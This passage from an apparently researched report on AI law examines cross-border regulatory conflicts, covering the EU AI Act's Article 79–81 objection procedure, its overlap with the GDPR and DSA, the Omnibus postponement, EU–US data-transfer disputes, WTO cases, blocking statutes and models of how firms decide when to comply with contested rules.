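|---|---|---|
| Spain orders a correction | 6 March 2028 | 6 March 2028 |
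| Last day to correct the software | 27 March | 27 March |
| Spain bans it and notifies the others | 3 April | 3 April |
| Last day to object | 3 July | 3 May |
| Commission's decision due, if anyone objects | 3 October | 2 June |

The company has to keep the software out of Spain from 3 April, even if Germany objects the next day, unless a Spanish court suspends the ban. It can probably keep selling the software elsewhere until the ban counts as justified or the Commission upholds it. But Article 79 requires companies to correct a faulty system everywhere in the EU, with no exception for a company that disputes the finding, so changing the software in every country would be safer.

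An objection on the last day doesn't extend the Commission's six-month deadline. If Germany waited until 3 July to object, the Commission would have only three months left.

The Act also doesn't specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. Spain's ban would probably continue, because Spain has to withdraw it only if the Commission finds it unjustified. Other countries wouldn't have to copy it, so the company would face different rules in different countries until the Commission decided.

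If neither the other authorities nor the Commission objects within three months, a single country's ban extends to all 27 member states. Deemed approval under Article 114 has a much smaller effect, because it applies only to the country that asked for a stricter rule. A member state that hasn't appointed an AI authority has nobody to object to a ban, although the Commission could still object.

The procedure applies only if the company fails to comply. If the French company obeys Spain's order within 15 working days, there is no ban for Germany to object to. This could be a problem if Spain required a feature that Germany considered unlawful. To get a ruling from the Commission, the company would have to disobey Spain, accept a ban there and hope for an objection. It could also challenge the order in a Spanish court, but the judgment wouldn't bind Germany.

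### When another EU law covers the same system

Many AI systems also fall under older EU laws, and the AI Act treats each of them differently.

Both the AI Act and the relevant product-safety law apply to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The manufacturer goes through a single assessment under the product law, which also covers the AI requirements. If the product law has a procedure for dangerous products equivalent to Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act, that procedure applies instead.

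The Commission must also decide where the two sets of rules duplicate each other. By 2 August 2027, it has to list the AI Act duties that companies can skip or reduce because a product law protects people at least as well. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto the list. The high-risk rules for these products start a year after that deadline, so manufacturers should know which duties apply before they have to comply. If the Commission is late, the Act's duties will apply in full.

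The Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Similarly, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

The GDPR normally prevails over the AI Act, which states that it "shall not affect" EU privacy law. One exception lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

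That exception could produce a true conflict. Suppose an AI authority orders a developer to test its hiring tool on applicants' real ethnicity data because synthetic data had missed a bias. A privacy regulator thinks synthetic data is good enough and forbids the test. The developer can't obey both, and neither law names anyone to decide between them. Articles 79 to 81 deal with objections from AI authorities, while the GDPR's procedure covers disputes among privacy regulators.

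The two regulators would still have to cooperate. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must consult privacy regulators when it assesses whether a company broke the GDPR, and can't contradict their decisions on the same conduct. If courts applied this reasoning to AI authorities, the privacy regulator's decision would probably prevail. A country can avoid some of these disputes by giving one body both jobs, as Luxembourg has proposed.

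The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Under the Omnibus, officials examining a platform's AI are to start with those assessments, and the AI Office can still investigate violations of the AI Act afterward. The Omnibus doesn't rank the two laws, but the Commission enforces both against these platforms, so each platform deals with one institution. The total of any fines under the two laws must be proportionate.

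### How the high-risk rules came to be postponed

High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. The Act's main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, and legislators completed the postponement just before the duties were due to start.

Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of product-safety laws delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

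| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

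The proposal suspended nothing, so the law still set the original date for eight months, and a company that ignored that date was relying on legislators to finish in time. The amendment took effect on the third day after publication, so if it had been published after 30 July, the high-risk duties would have started. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) described the timing as "the very last minute."

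The Act's original bans had applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models were already in force. Most of the remaining provisions, including Articles 79 to 81, started on schedule on 2 August 2026.

### The case for and against the delay

The best argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and standards turn such requirements into specific tests. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

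Many countries had also not appointed authorities. Without standards or authorities, companies would have had to guess what the rules meant, and countries might have applied them differently. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament argued that the changes would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

The delay also has critics who think the Act is too strict. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later start date doesn't fix this.

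People whose job or loan applications go through these systems have the opposite objection, that they must wait 16 more months for the Act's protections because public bodies and standards organizations missed their deadlines. Existing privacy and discrimination law still protects them, but it doesn't impose all of the Act's duties.

The delay will also leave some systems exempt after it ends, because the high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in June 2027 would have been covered under the original date, but it is now exempt until its developer makes such a change, or until August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. Developers update AI products often, so many exemptions may not last long, but that depends on how strictly authorities interpret "significant."

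The lack of standards justified some delay, since complying without them would have been expensive and uncertain. It doesn't justify the wider exemption, because a tool launched in 2027 could be made to comply once the standards exist.

The new dates may also be too early. The Commission had proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around but don't allow for further delays. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, the one on quality management.

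### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name authorities to police AI systems and authorities to approve the organizations that certify them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that only 9 of the 27 had named both kinds by 17 June 2026. Another 12, including France and Germany, had made partial progress, and 6 had named neither.

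Even this count may be too high. It includes Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark still hadn't appointed a national supervisor. The 2025 law may not cover the duties that started in August 2026. On the other hand, more countries have probably made appointments since June.

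The Commission can take legal action against countries that missed the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. That could take years, and in the meantime a country without an authority can't start an Article 79 case.

This helps explain why there is no public record of a national ban under Article 79 or a Commission decision under Article 81. The procedure is also new. Even if an authority had notified a ban for an ordinary violation on 3 August 2026, the first working day it could, the Commission's decision wouldn't be due until February 2027. Until December 2027, authorities can use the procedure only for banned practices and for transparency violations that put people at risk.

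The new ban on sexual images could provide an early case, because it took effect on 2 December and has the shorter deadlines. The procedure in Articles 79 to 81 would apply to a small company's "nudification" app built on someone else's model, but not to Grok, because xAI also developed the underlying model. A national authority worried about Grok would have to ask the AI Office to act, and could wait four months to learn whether it would.

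## Conflicts between countries

The European Commission can settle a dispute between Spain and Germany over an AI system because both countries gave the EU that power by treaty. No institution has similar power over both the EU and the United States. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears cases only between states, so neither the EU nor a company can be a party. The United States also withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

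When American and European rules conflict, the two sides have to rely on their own courts, on trade law or on negotiation. The longest-running example is the dispute over sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. It began in 2013 and has twice left companies without a valid transatlantic data agreement.

### Two data agreements that failed in court

EU law lets a company send personal data freely to a country whose privacy protection the European Commission has found adequate. For other countries, the company usually relies on standard contractual clauses, a template contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. An AI developer whose Irish subsidiary sends users' conversations to American servers needs one of these legal bases.

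The United States has no general federal privacy law, so in 2000 the Commission approved a voluntary system called Safe Harbor. American companies that joined promised to follow its privacy principles, and the FTC could act against those that broke their promises.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's privacy regulator that Facebook was exposing his data to this surveillance. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had approved Safe Harbor.

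Schrems sued, and an Irish court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In October 2015 the Court annulled the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor (*Schrems I*). Its successor, Privacy Shield, gave Europeans an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled the approval of Privacy Shield in *Schrems II* (2020), partly because the ombudsperson couldn't give intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress.

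| Period | Framework in force | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2000 to 6 October 2015 | Safe Harbor | About 15 years |
| 6 October 2015 to 12 July 2016 | None | 280 days |
| 12 July 2016 to 16 July 2020 | Privacy Shield | About 4 years |
| 16 July 2020 to 10 July 2023 | None | 1,089 days |
| Since 10 July 2023 | Data Privacy Framework | More than 3 years so far |

The underlying conflict is close to a true one. American law can compel a company such as Facebook to give data to intelligence agencies, while EU law forbids the company to expose the data to such access. Facebook could obey both only by keeping Europeans' data out of reach of American law, which is hard for an American company. The Court of Justice can't change American surveillance law, so it can only stop the data from leaving Europe.

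### What companies did in the 280 days after Safe Harbor

The Court gave companies no transition period. From the day of the ruling, they could no longer rely on Safe Harbor for any transfer and needed another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses, internal rules approved by regulators or, in some cases, a person's consent.

European regulators were more patient than the Court. Ten days after the ruling, they jointly declared that transfers still relying on Safe Harbor were unlawful. But they gave the EU and the United States until the end of January 2016 to find a solution before they would begin coordinated enforcement. Negotiators announced Privacy Shield on 2 February, two days after the deadline, and most regulators kept waiting until the Commission approved it in July.

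More than 4,000 companies had used Safe Harbor, and many of them replaced it with standard contractual clauses. In June 2016 Hamburg's regulator fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks company Punica a total of €28,000 for switching too slowly. The regulator reduced the penalties because all three had adopted the clauses by then.

Switching from Safe Harbor to contractual clauses did little to protect data from surveillance, because a contract between two companies doesn't bind the National Security Agency. Regulators were in effect enforcing a paperwork requirement while they waited for a political agreement.

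### Three years without a framework, and Meta's fine

*Schrems II* made that approach harder to defend. The Court upheld the standard clauses but required companies to check whether the destination country's law allowed the recipient to keep its promises. If it didn't, the company had to add effective protection or stop sending the data. If the company did neither, regulators had to step in. The Court also refused to keep Privacy Shield in force temporarily, reasoning that companies could still make certain necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad.

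This time regulators said there would be no grace period. They advised companies that encryption could protect data if the keys stayed in Europe, but found no effective technical measure for a cloud service that needs to read the data. An AI model normally has to read a question to answer it, so this encryption would have been little help to a chatbot company.

Most companies signed the clauses, wrote an assessment of American law and kept sending data. noyb, which Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints in August 2020 about websites that used Google and Facebook tools. Austria's regulator made the first decision in December 2021, 17 months after the judgment, and found a website's use of Google Analytics unlawful. French and Italian regulators reached similar conclusions in 2022. The regulators mostly told websites to change their practices and imposed no fines.

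The Commission itself made an unlawful transfer during this period. In March 2022 a German man registered for an event on one of its websites by logging in with Facebook, which sent his IP address to the United States. Wery (2025), in *L'arroseur arrosé*, reported that the EU's General Court held the Commission liable for the transfer and awarded the man €400.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, faced a far larger penalty for the delay. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator imposed the €1.2 billion fine that the European Data Protection Board had required. It also gave Meta five months to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States, and six months to stop unlawfully storing the data it had already sent. Nearly ten years had passed since Schrems's first complaint. Meta appealed, and objected that regulators had singled it out for using the same clauses as thousands of other companies.

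The objection fairly describes enforcement. But the surveillance law that concerned the Court clearly covers Meta, which transferred data on a huge scale. It had also known since July 2020 that the clauses might not be enough. In its annual report for 2021, it warned investors that without a new framework it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe.

The new framework took effect on 10 July 2023, about three months before Meta's first deadline. Meta joined it and apparently never had to interrupt the transfers.

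A new framework doesn't cancel liability for earlier data transfers. In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without a valid legal basis. Uber had stopped using the standard clauses in 2021 and joined the new framework only at the end of 2023. Uber might have avoided the fine by keeping the clauses, even though their protection against surveillance was doubtful.

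### The Data Privacy Framework and its challengers

The current agreement depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and led to a Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that hears Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court to annul the Commission's approval of the agreement. He also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*).

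Latombe also asked the General Court to suspend the framework during the case. The court's president refused in October 2023 because Latombe hadn't shown urgency, so companies could keep using the framework. On 3 September 2025 the General Court dismissed the case. It accepted that the review court was independent enough and that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval as long as a court could review the collection afterwards.

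The judges assessed the Commission's decision as of July 2023, so they didn't consider later events such as President Trump's removal of Democratic members of a board that oversees surveillance. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, considered the framework politically fragile because the Court of Justice hasn't tested it and it is vulnerable to changes in Washington.

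Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission. Microsoft has also received permission to support the Commission, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

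The US Supreme Court created another problem on 29 June 2026 when it upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause (*Trump v. Slaughter*). EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's approval of those transfers. noyb asked the Commission to withdraw the approval in an orderly way.

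*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission in July to review the framework. EU and US officials think the framework can continue. Alex Greenstein, who runs it for the US Commerce Department, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitrators have had a chance to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

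Greenstein's answer addresses whether the FTC will do its job, but not noyb's legal point that the EU requires the enforcer to be independent even if it performs well. Latombe's appeal may not settle this, because the ruling came three years after the decision under review. Schrems told IAPP, the association that published Duball's report, that he was drafting a new challenge, but he hadn't filed it by mid-November.

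More than 3,700 companies and other organizations rely on the framework, and they can keep doing so until the Court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. A withdrawal would be much easier for them to manage because the Commission could announce an end date, whereas the Court ended both earlier frameworks on the day it ruled.

A company can sign standard clauses as a backup, but their value depends on why the framework fails. If the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the clauses would probably survive, because other institutions enforce them. If it objected to surveillance, the clauses would have the same weakness as in 2020.

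### When delay itself breaks a trade agreement

A government that thinks another country's rules unfairly restrict its exports can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Companies can't sue there, so they have to persuade their government to do it. In *EC–Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's failure to approve genetically modified crops.

The EU had a procedure for approving genetically modified crops but approved no new ones for several years after October 1998. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EU adopted rules on labeling and tracing the products. No law suspended the procedure, and the EU denied that a moratorium existed. American growers estimated that they were losing about $300 million a year in corn sales.

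The three countries complained in May 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in September 2006. It found that the EU had in practice stopped making final decisions between June 1999 and August 2003. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel considered the reason for the delay as well as its length, and found that waiting for better legislation didn't justify it. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, but it didn't decide whether the crops were safe.

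The panel took 37 months from its creation to its report, although WTO rules set a limit of nine. By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with a type of sweet corn in May 2004. Exporters got no compensation for the lost years, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. A losing country has to bring its rules into line within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to impose trade sanctions equal to the continuing harm.

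The ruling had limited effect even on future policy. The panel had also ruled against bans on particular crops in six member states, but EU governments repeatedly voted against making those states lift them. Canada and Argentina settled in exchange for regular talks with the EU. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 but put the request on hold. In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half of them used the option.

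A similar duty could apply to AI. The food agreement doesn't cover chatbots, but the WTO's agreement on services requires governments to decide on applications within a reasonable period in markets they have opened to foreign suppliers. If Congress required federal approval for advanced models, as Senator Schiff has proposed, and a regulator left a French developer's application unanswered for two years, the EU could complain. The United States would probably reply that the agreement lets governments protect their national security.

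### Why nobody hears WTO appeals

A country that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. Every WTO member must agree to an appointment, and the United States has blocked appointments since 2017. It argued that the body missed its 90-day deadline for rulings, treated its earlier decisions as binding precedents and created obligations that governments hadn't accepted.

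Two of the last three members of the WTO's Appellate Body finished their terms on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case. Countries can still file appeals, and a panel's report doesn't become binding while an appeal is pending. Because the body now has no members, a losing government can keep its rule indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on nickel ore exports.

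The EU and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined. If the United States won a panel ruling against part of the EU AI Act, the EU could appeal and leave the Act in force. The United States could do the same if the EU won a ruling against an American rule. This favors the government whose rule is being challenged.

### American trade pressure on EU digital rules

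President Trump has mostly used threats instead of WTO cases. In February 2025 he told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. That April, the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act.

In August 2025 the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. The joint statement committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that its digital laws weren't part of the deal. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

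In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative's office named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. The State Department then banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country.

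The Supreme Court weakened this strategy in February 2026, when it held that the emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs didn't authorize them. He can still use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unreasonable foreign practices, but only after an investigation that can take up to a year. The EU has a 2023 regulation against economic coercion, which gives the Commission four months to examine a threat before member states vote on whether it amounts to coercion. The EU doesn't appear to have used the regulation against the United States.

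It's hard to tell how much American pressure changed the AI Act. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules five days before Lutnick's demand, after months of American complaints. But the technical standards were also late, and more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The rules on general-purpose models affect American developers most, yet the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule in August 2026. Those rules would have been the more obvious ones to postpone if American pressure had been the main cause.

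Threats also come with no deadlines and no neutral judge. A tariff falls on exporters of cars or wine that have nothing to do with AI, and a company can't challenge an informal threat in court. AI developers have to obey the EU's law until the EU changes it.

### The AI treaty that isn't yet in force

Governments chose not to include a court or other neutral judge in the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. Under Article 29 (Council of Europe, 2024), countries that disagree about the treaty's meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, but the treaty sets no deadline for resolving it.

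The treaty also leaves countries a lot of freedom over private companies. A government can apply the treaty's principles to them directly, as Norway chose to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. A federal country can limit its commitments so that the treaty binds the national government, which only has to encourage its states to follow it. If the United States ratified the treaty on those terms, the treaty wouldn't settle a conflict between California's law and a federal one.

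EU countries apply EU rules with one another on subjects the treaty covers, so a dispute between France and Germany over an AI system would go through the AI Act's procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the EU itself is to join the treaty, and that it will carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. A company in the EU therefore gets no separate treaty duties.

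The arrangement could still change. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its countries. If it doesn't get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that those countries join as well.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but no other ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify, and at least three of them must be member states because the EU isn't one. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on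 1 May.

### When one country's law forbids what another's requires

When countries share no court, a company caught in a true conflict usually goes before a national judge, who starts from that country's law. Some governments try to influence the outcome with a blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey a particular foreign law.

The EU adopted a blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions that applied to European companies' business with Cuba and Iran. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws without the European Commission's permission. The Commission can give permission if disobeying those laws would seriously harm the company or the EU. It has no deadline to answer, and the ban applies while the company waits.

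The Court of Justice interpreted the statute in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, paid the German company Telekom about €2,000 a month for phone and internet service at its Hamburg branch. The United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018, and Telekom canceled the contracts 11 days later. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, so breaching American sanctions could have been very expensive.

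The Court held that the EU ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply with the American sanctions. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was following the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination. The court must first weigh the purpose of the blocking statute against the losses the company would face, and it can consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission, which Telekom had not done.

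Under *Bank Melli*, a more severe American penalty gives a company a stronger argument that enforcing the European ban would be disproportionate, so the statute is weakest in the cases where companies most need a clear answer.

American judges also put their own law first, but they consider foreign law too. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an American court could order French companies to hand over evidence despite a French blocking statute. Judges are supposed to weigh the importance of the evidence against the other country's interests. In an earlier case, *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Court held that a judge shouldn't dismiss a company's lawsuit for failing to produce documents if Swiss criminal law had prevented it from doing so and it had tried in good faith to get them.

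In May 2025, OpenAI faced a possible conflict between a US court order and EU law. In a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise delete, including those that privacy laws might require it to delete. EU law generally gives people a right to have their data erased, except when the data is needed for legal claims. It was unclear whether that exception covered millions of conversations with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI challenged the order but obeyed it in the meantime, and its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

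## What AI developers do while a conflict is undecided

In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI had to obey a court order. Companies have more choice when the disputed rule is a statute that nobody has enforced yet. They can comply at once or wait to see whether the rule survives. Economists have studied similar decisions since the early 1980s.

### When it pays to wait

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied investments that a company can't undo. Delay has a cost, such as lost sales, but gives the company time to learn whether the investment would be a mistake. Bernanke's 1980 working paper gives the rule that a company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

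Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids an even chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $550. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, developed this approach into a textbook.

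A company that complies with a contested law usually can't recover the money if a court later strikes the law down. Suppose compliance costs $10 million, the fine for not having complied is $15 million, and the law survives with probability p. Complying now costs $10 million either way. Waiting costs nothing if the law is struck down, but $25 million if it survives, because the company must then pay the fine and still comply. Waiting therefore costs $25p million on average, so complying early is cheaper only if p exceeds 0.4.

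| Chance that the rule survives | Comply now | Wait, with a fine | Wait, with no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| 60% | $10 million | $15 million | $6 million |
| 80% | $10 million | $20 million | $8 million |

If developers can't be fined for not complying while a conflict is undecided, they are always better off waiting to comply unless the rule is certain to survive. The court order in xAI's Colorado case creates roughly this situation.

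The result also depends on how much of the compliance cost is extra. If $8 million of the $10 million pays for safety tests that a developer would run anyway, the extra cost is only $2 million. Waiting then costs $17p million, and early compliance is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.12. A small fine raises the threshold. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so for a developer facing $10 million of extra costs and one such fine, early compliance is cheaper only if p exceeds about 0.91.

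Bernanke also noted that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it won't shrink soon. A developer that expects a court ruling in March may sensibly wait for it, but one that hopes Congress will preempt state AI laws may learn nothing useful for years.

This simple model leaves out a lot. A company that ignores a safety law may lose customers or staff even if it never pays a fine, and injured people may sue it. These risks make early compliance more attractive, but a regulator may never notice the violation, which makes waiting cheaper. The model also holds p fixed, although a company can try to lower it by suing or lobbying. And it includes only the company's own costs, so $50 million of harm to the public from waiting wouldn't change the calculation unless somebody could make the company pay.

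### What research on other companies has found

No study appears to have measured how AI developers respond to undecided conflicts. The closest evidence is about American public companies that answer to several federal agencies at once.

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, into 100 topics. They measured how widely agencies shared each topic between 1994 and 2019, and used companies' annual reports to estimate which topics affected each company. Their data cover 60,573 company-years, according to a summary of the study.

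Companies with more fragmented oversight had higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. The effects are modest. In a 2022 draft of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation was associated with overhead costs that were 3.8 percent of a standard deviation higher and return on assets that was up to 5 percent of a standard deviation lower. The study controlled for the amount of regulation and compared companies within the same industry and year, which rules out some other explanations but not all.

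The effects were weaker when agencies wrote their documents together, which suggests that inconsistent rules cost companies more than duplicated ones. Fragmentation also kept new firms out of an industry and pushed some small ones to leave. A related study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, found that fragmentation deters takeovers that were barely worthwhile.

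These findings support the complaint that inconsistent rules are expensive. But they concern federal agencies under one president, so they may not apply to rival states, and the research doesn't distinguish settled disagreements from open ones.

Research on policy uncertainty tests the theory of waiting more directly. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), Gulen and Ion found that American companies invested less when government policy was uncertain, especially if their investments were hard to reverse. Uncertain policy often coincides with a weak economy, though, so it's difficult to separate their effects completely.

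Surveys on AI rules mostly cover companies that use AI, not those that develop it. In a US Chamber of Commerce poll reported by Retail Dive, 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. The Chamber lobbies for a national standard, and the businesses' worry doesn't show that they changed their plans. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Emerging Tech, Escalating Risks*, a survey of the law firm's clients, found that most were continuing to adopt AI despite the unclear rules.

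Advisers have told companies not to wait. In March 2026, Ryan Thompson of the law firm Hogan Lovells told S&P Global that a company already following a state law should continue until a court blocks it. Bryan McGowan of the consultancy KPMG said most large companies were building a general AI program around international standards rather than a separate one for each state. KPMG hadn't significantly changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed regulatory changes. Both men sell compliance advice, but a general program makes sense if most of it would be useful under any likely law.

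### How AI developers have responded

To judge whether an undecided conflict caused a company's conduct, we can ask whether the company would have done the same if the rule had been certain to remain in force.

| Response | Example | Same conduct under a settled rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, December 2025 | Probably |
| Using one framework for several laws | OpenAI, May 2026 | Probably |
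| Signing the EU code of practice | 26 companies by August 2025 | Probably |
| Refusing to sign it | Meta, July 2025 | Probably |
| Withholding a product from one region | Meta and Apple, mid-2024 | Unclear |
| Releasing a reduced regional version | Meta, March 2025 | Unclear |
| Suing | xAI, April 2026 | Probably |
| Lobbying for one national rule | OpenAI, June 2026 | Partly |

### Safety frameworks for California and Europe

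Anthropic released its SB 53 safety framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days earlier, but Anthropic still went ahead with the release.

Anthropic keeps this compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it. If a court struck down SB 53, the company could withdraw the framework and keep the policy.

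OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as both its safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU code of practice calls for. The document covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, which is on the code's list of risks but not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore follows the code's broader list everywhere on paper, though it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

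OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company already had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the delay doesn't show that it was waiting for the law to be invalidated.

Most large developers had frontier AI safety policies before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, starting in September 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) lists versions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in place before the governor signed SB 53. Neither the dispute between Washington and the states nor SB 53 alone can explain why these policies exist.

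The laws probably influenced later versions of the developers' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the same five developers published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

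### Signing or refusing the EU code of practice

The final version of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would by proving compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

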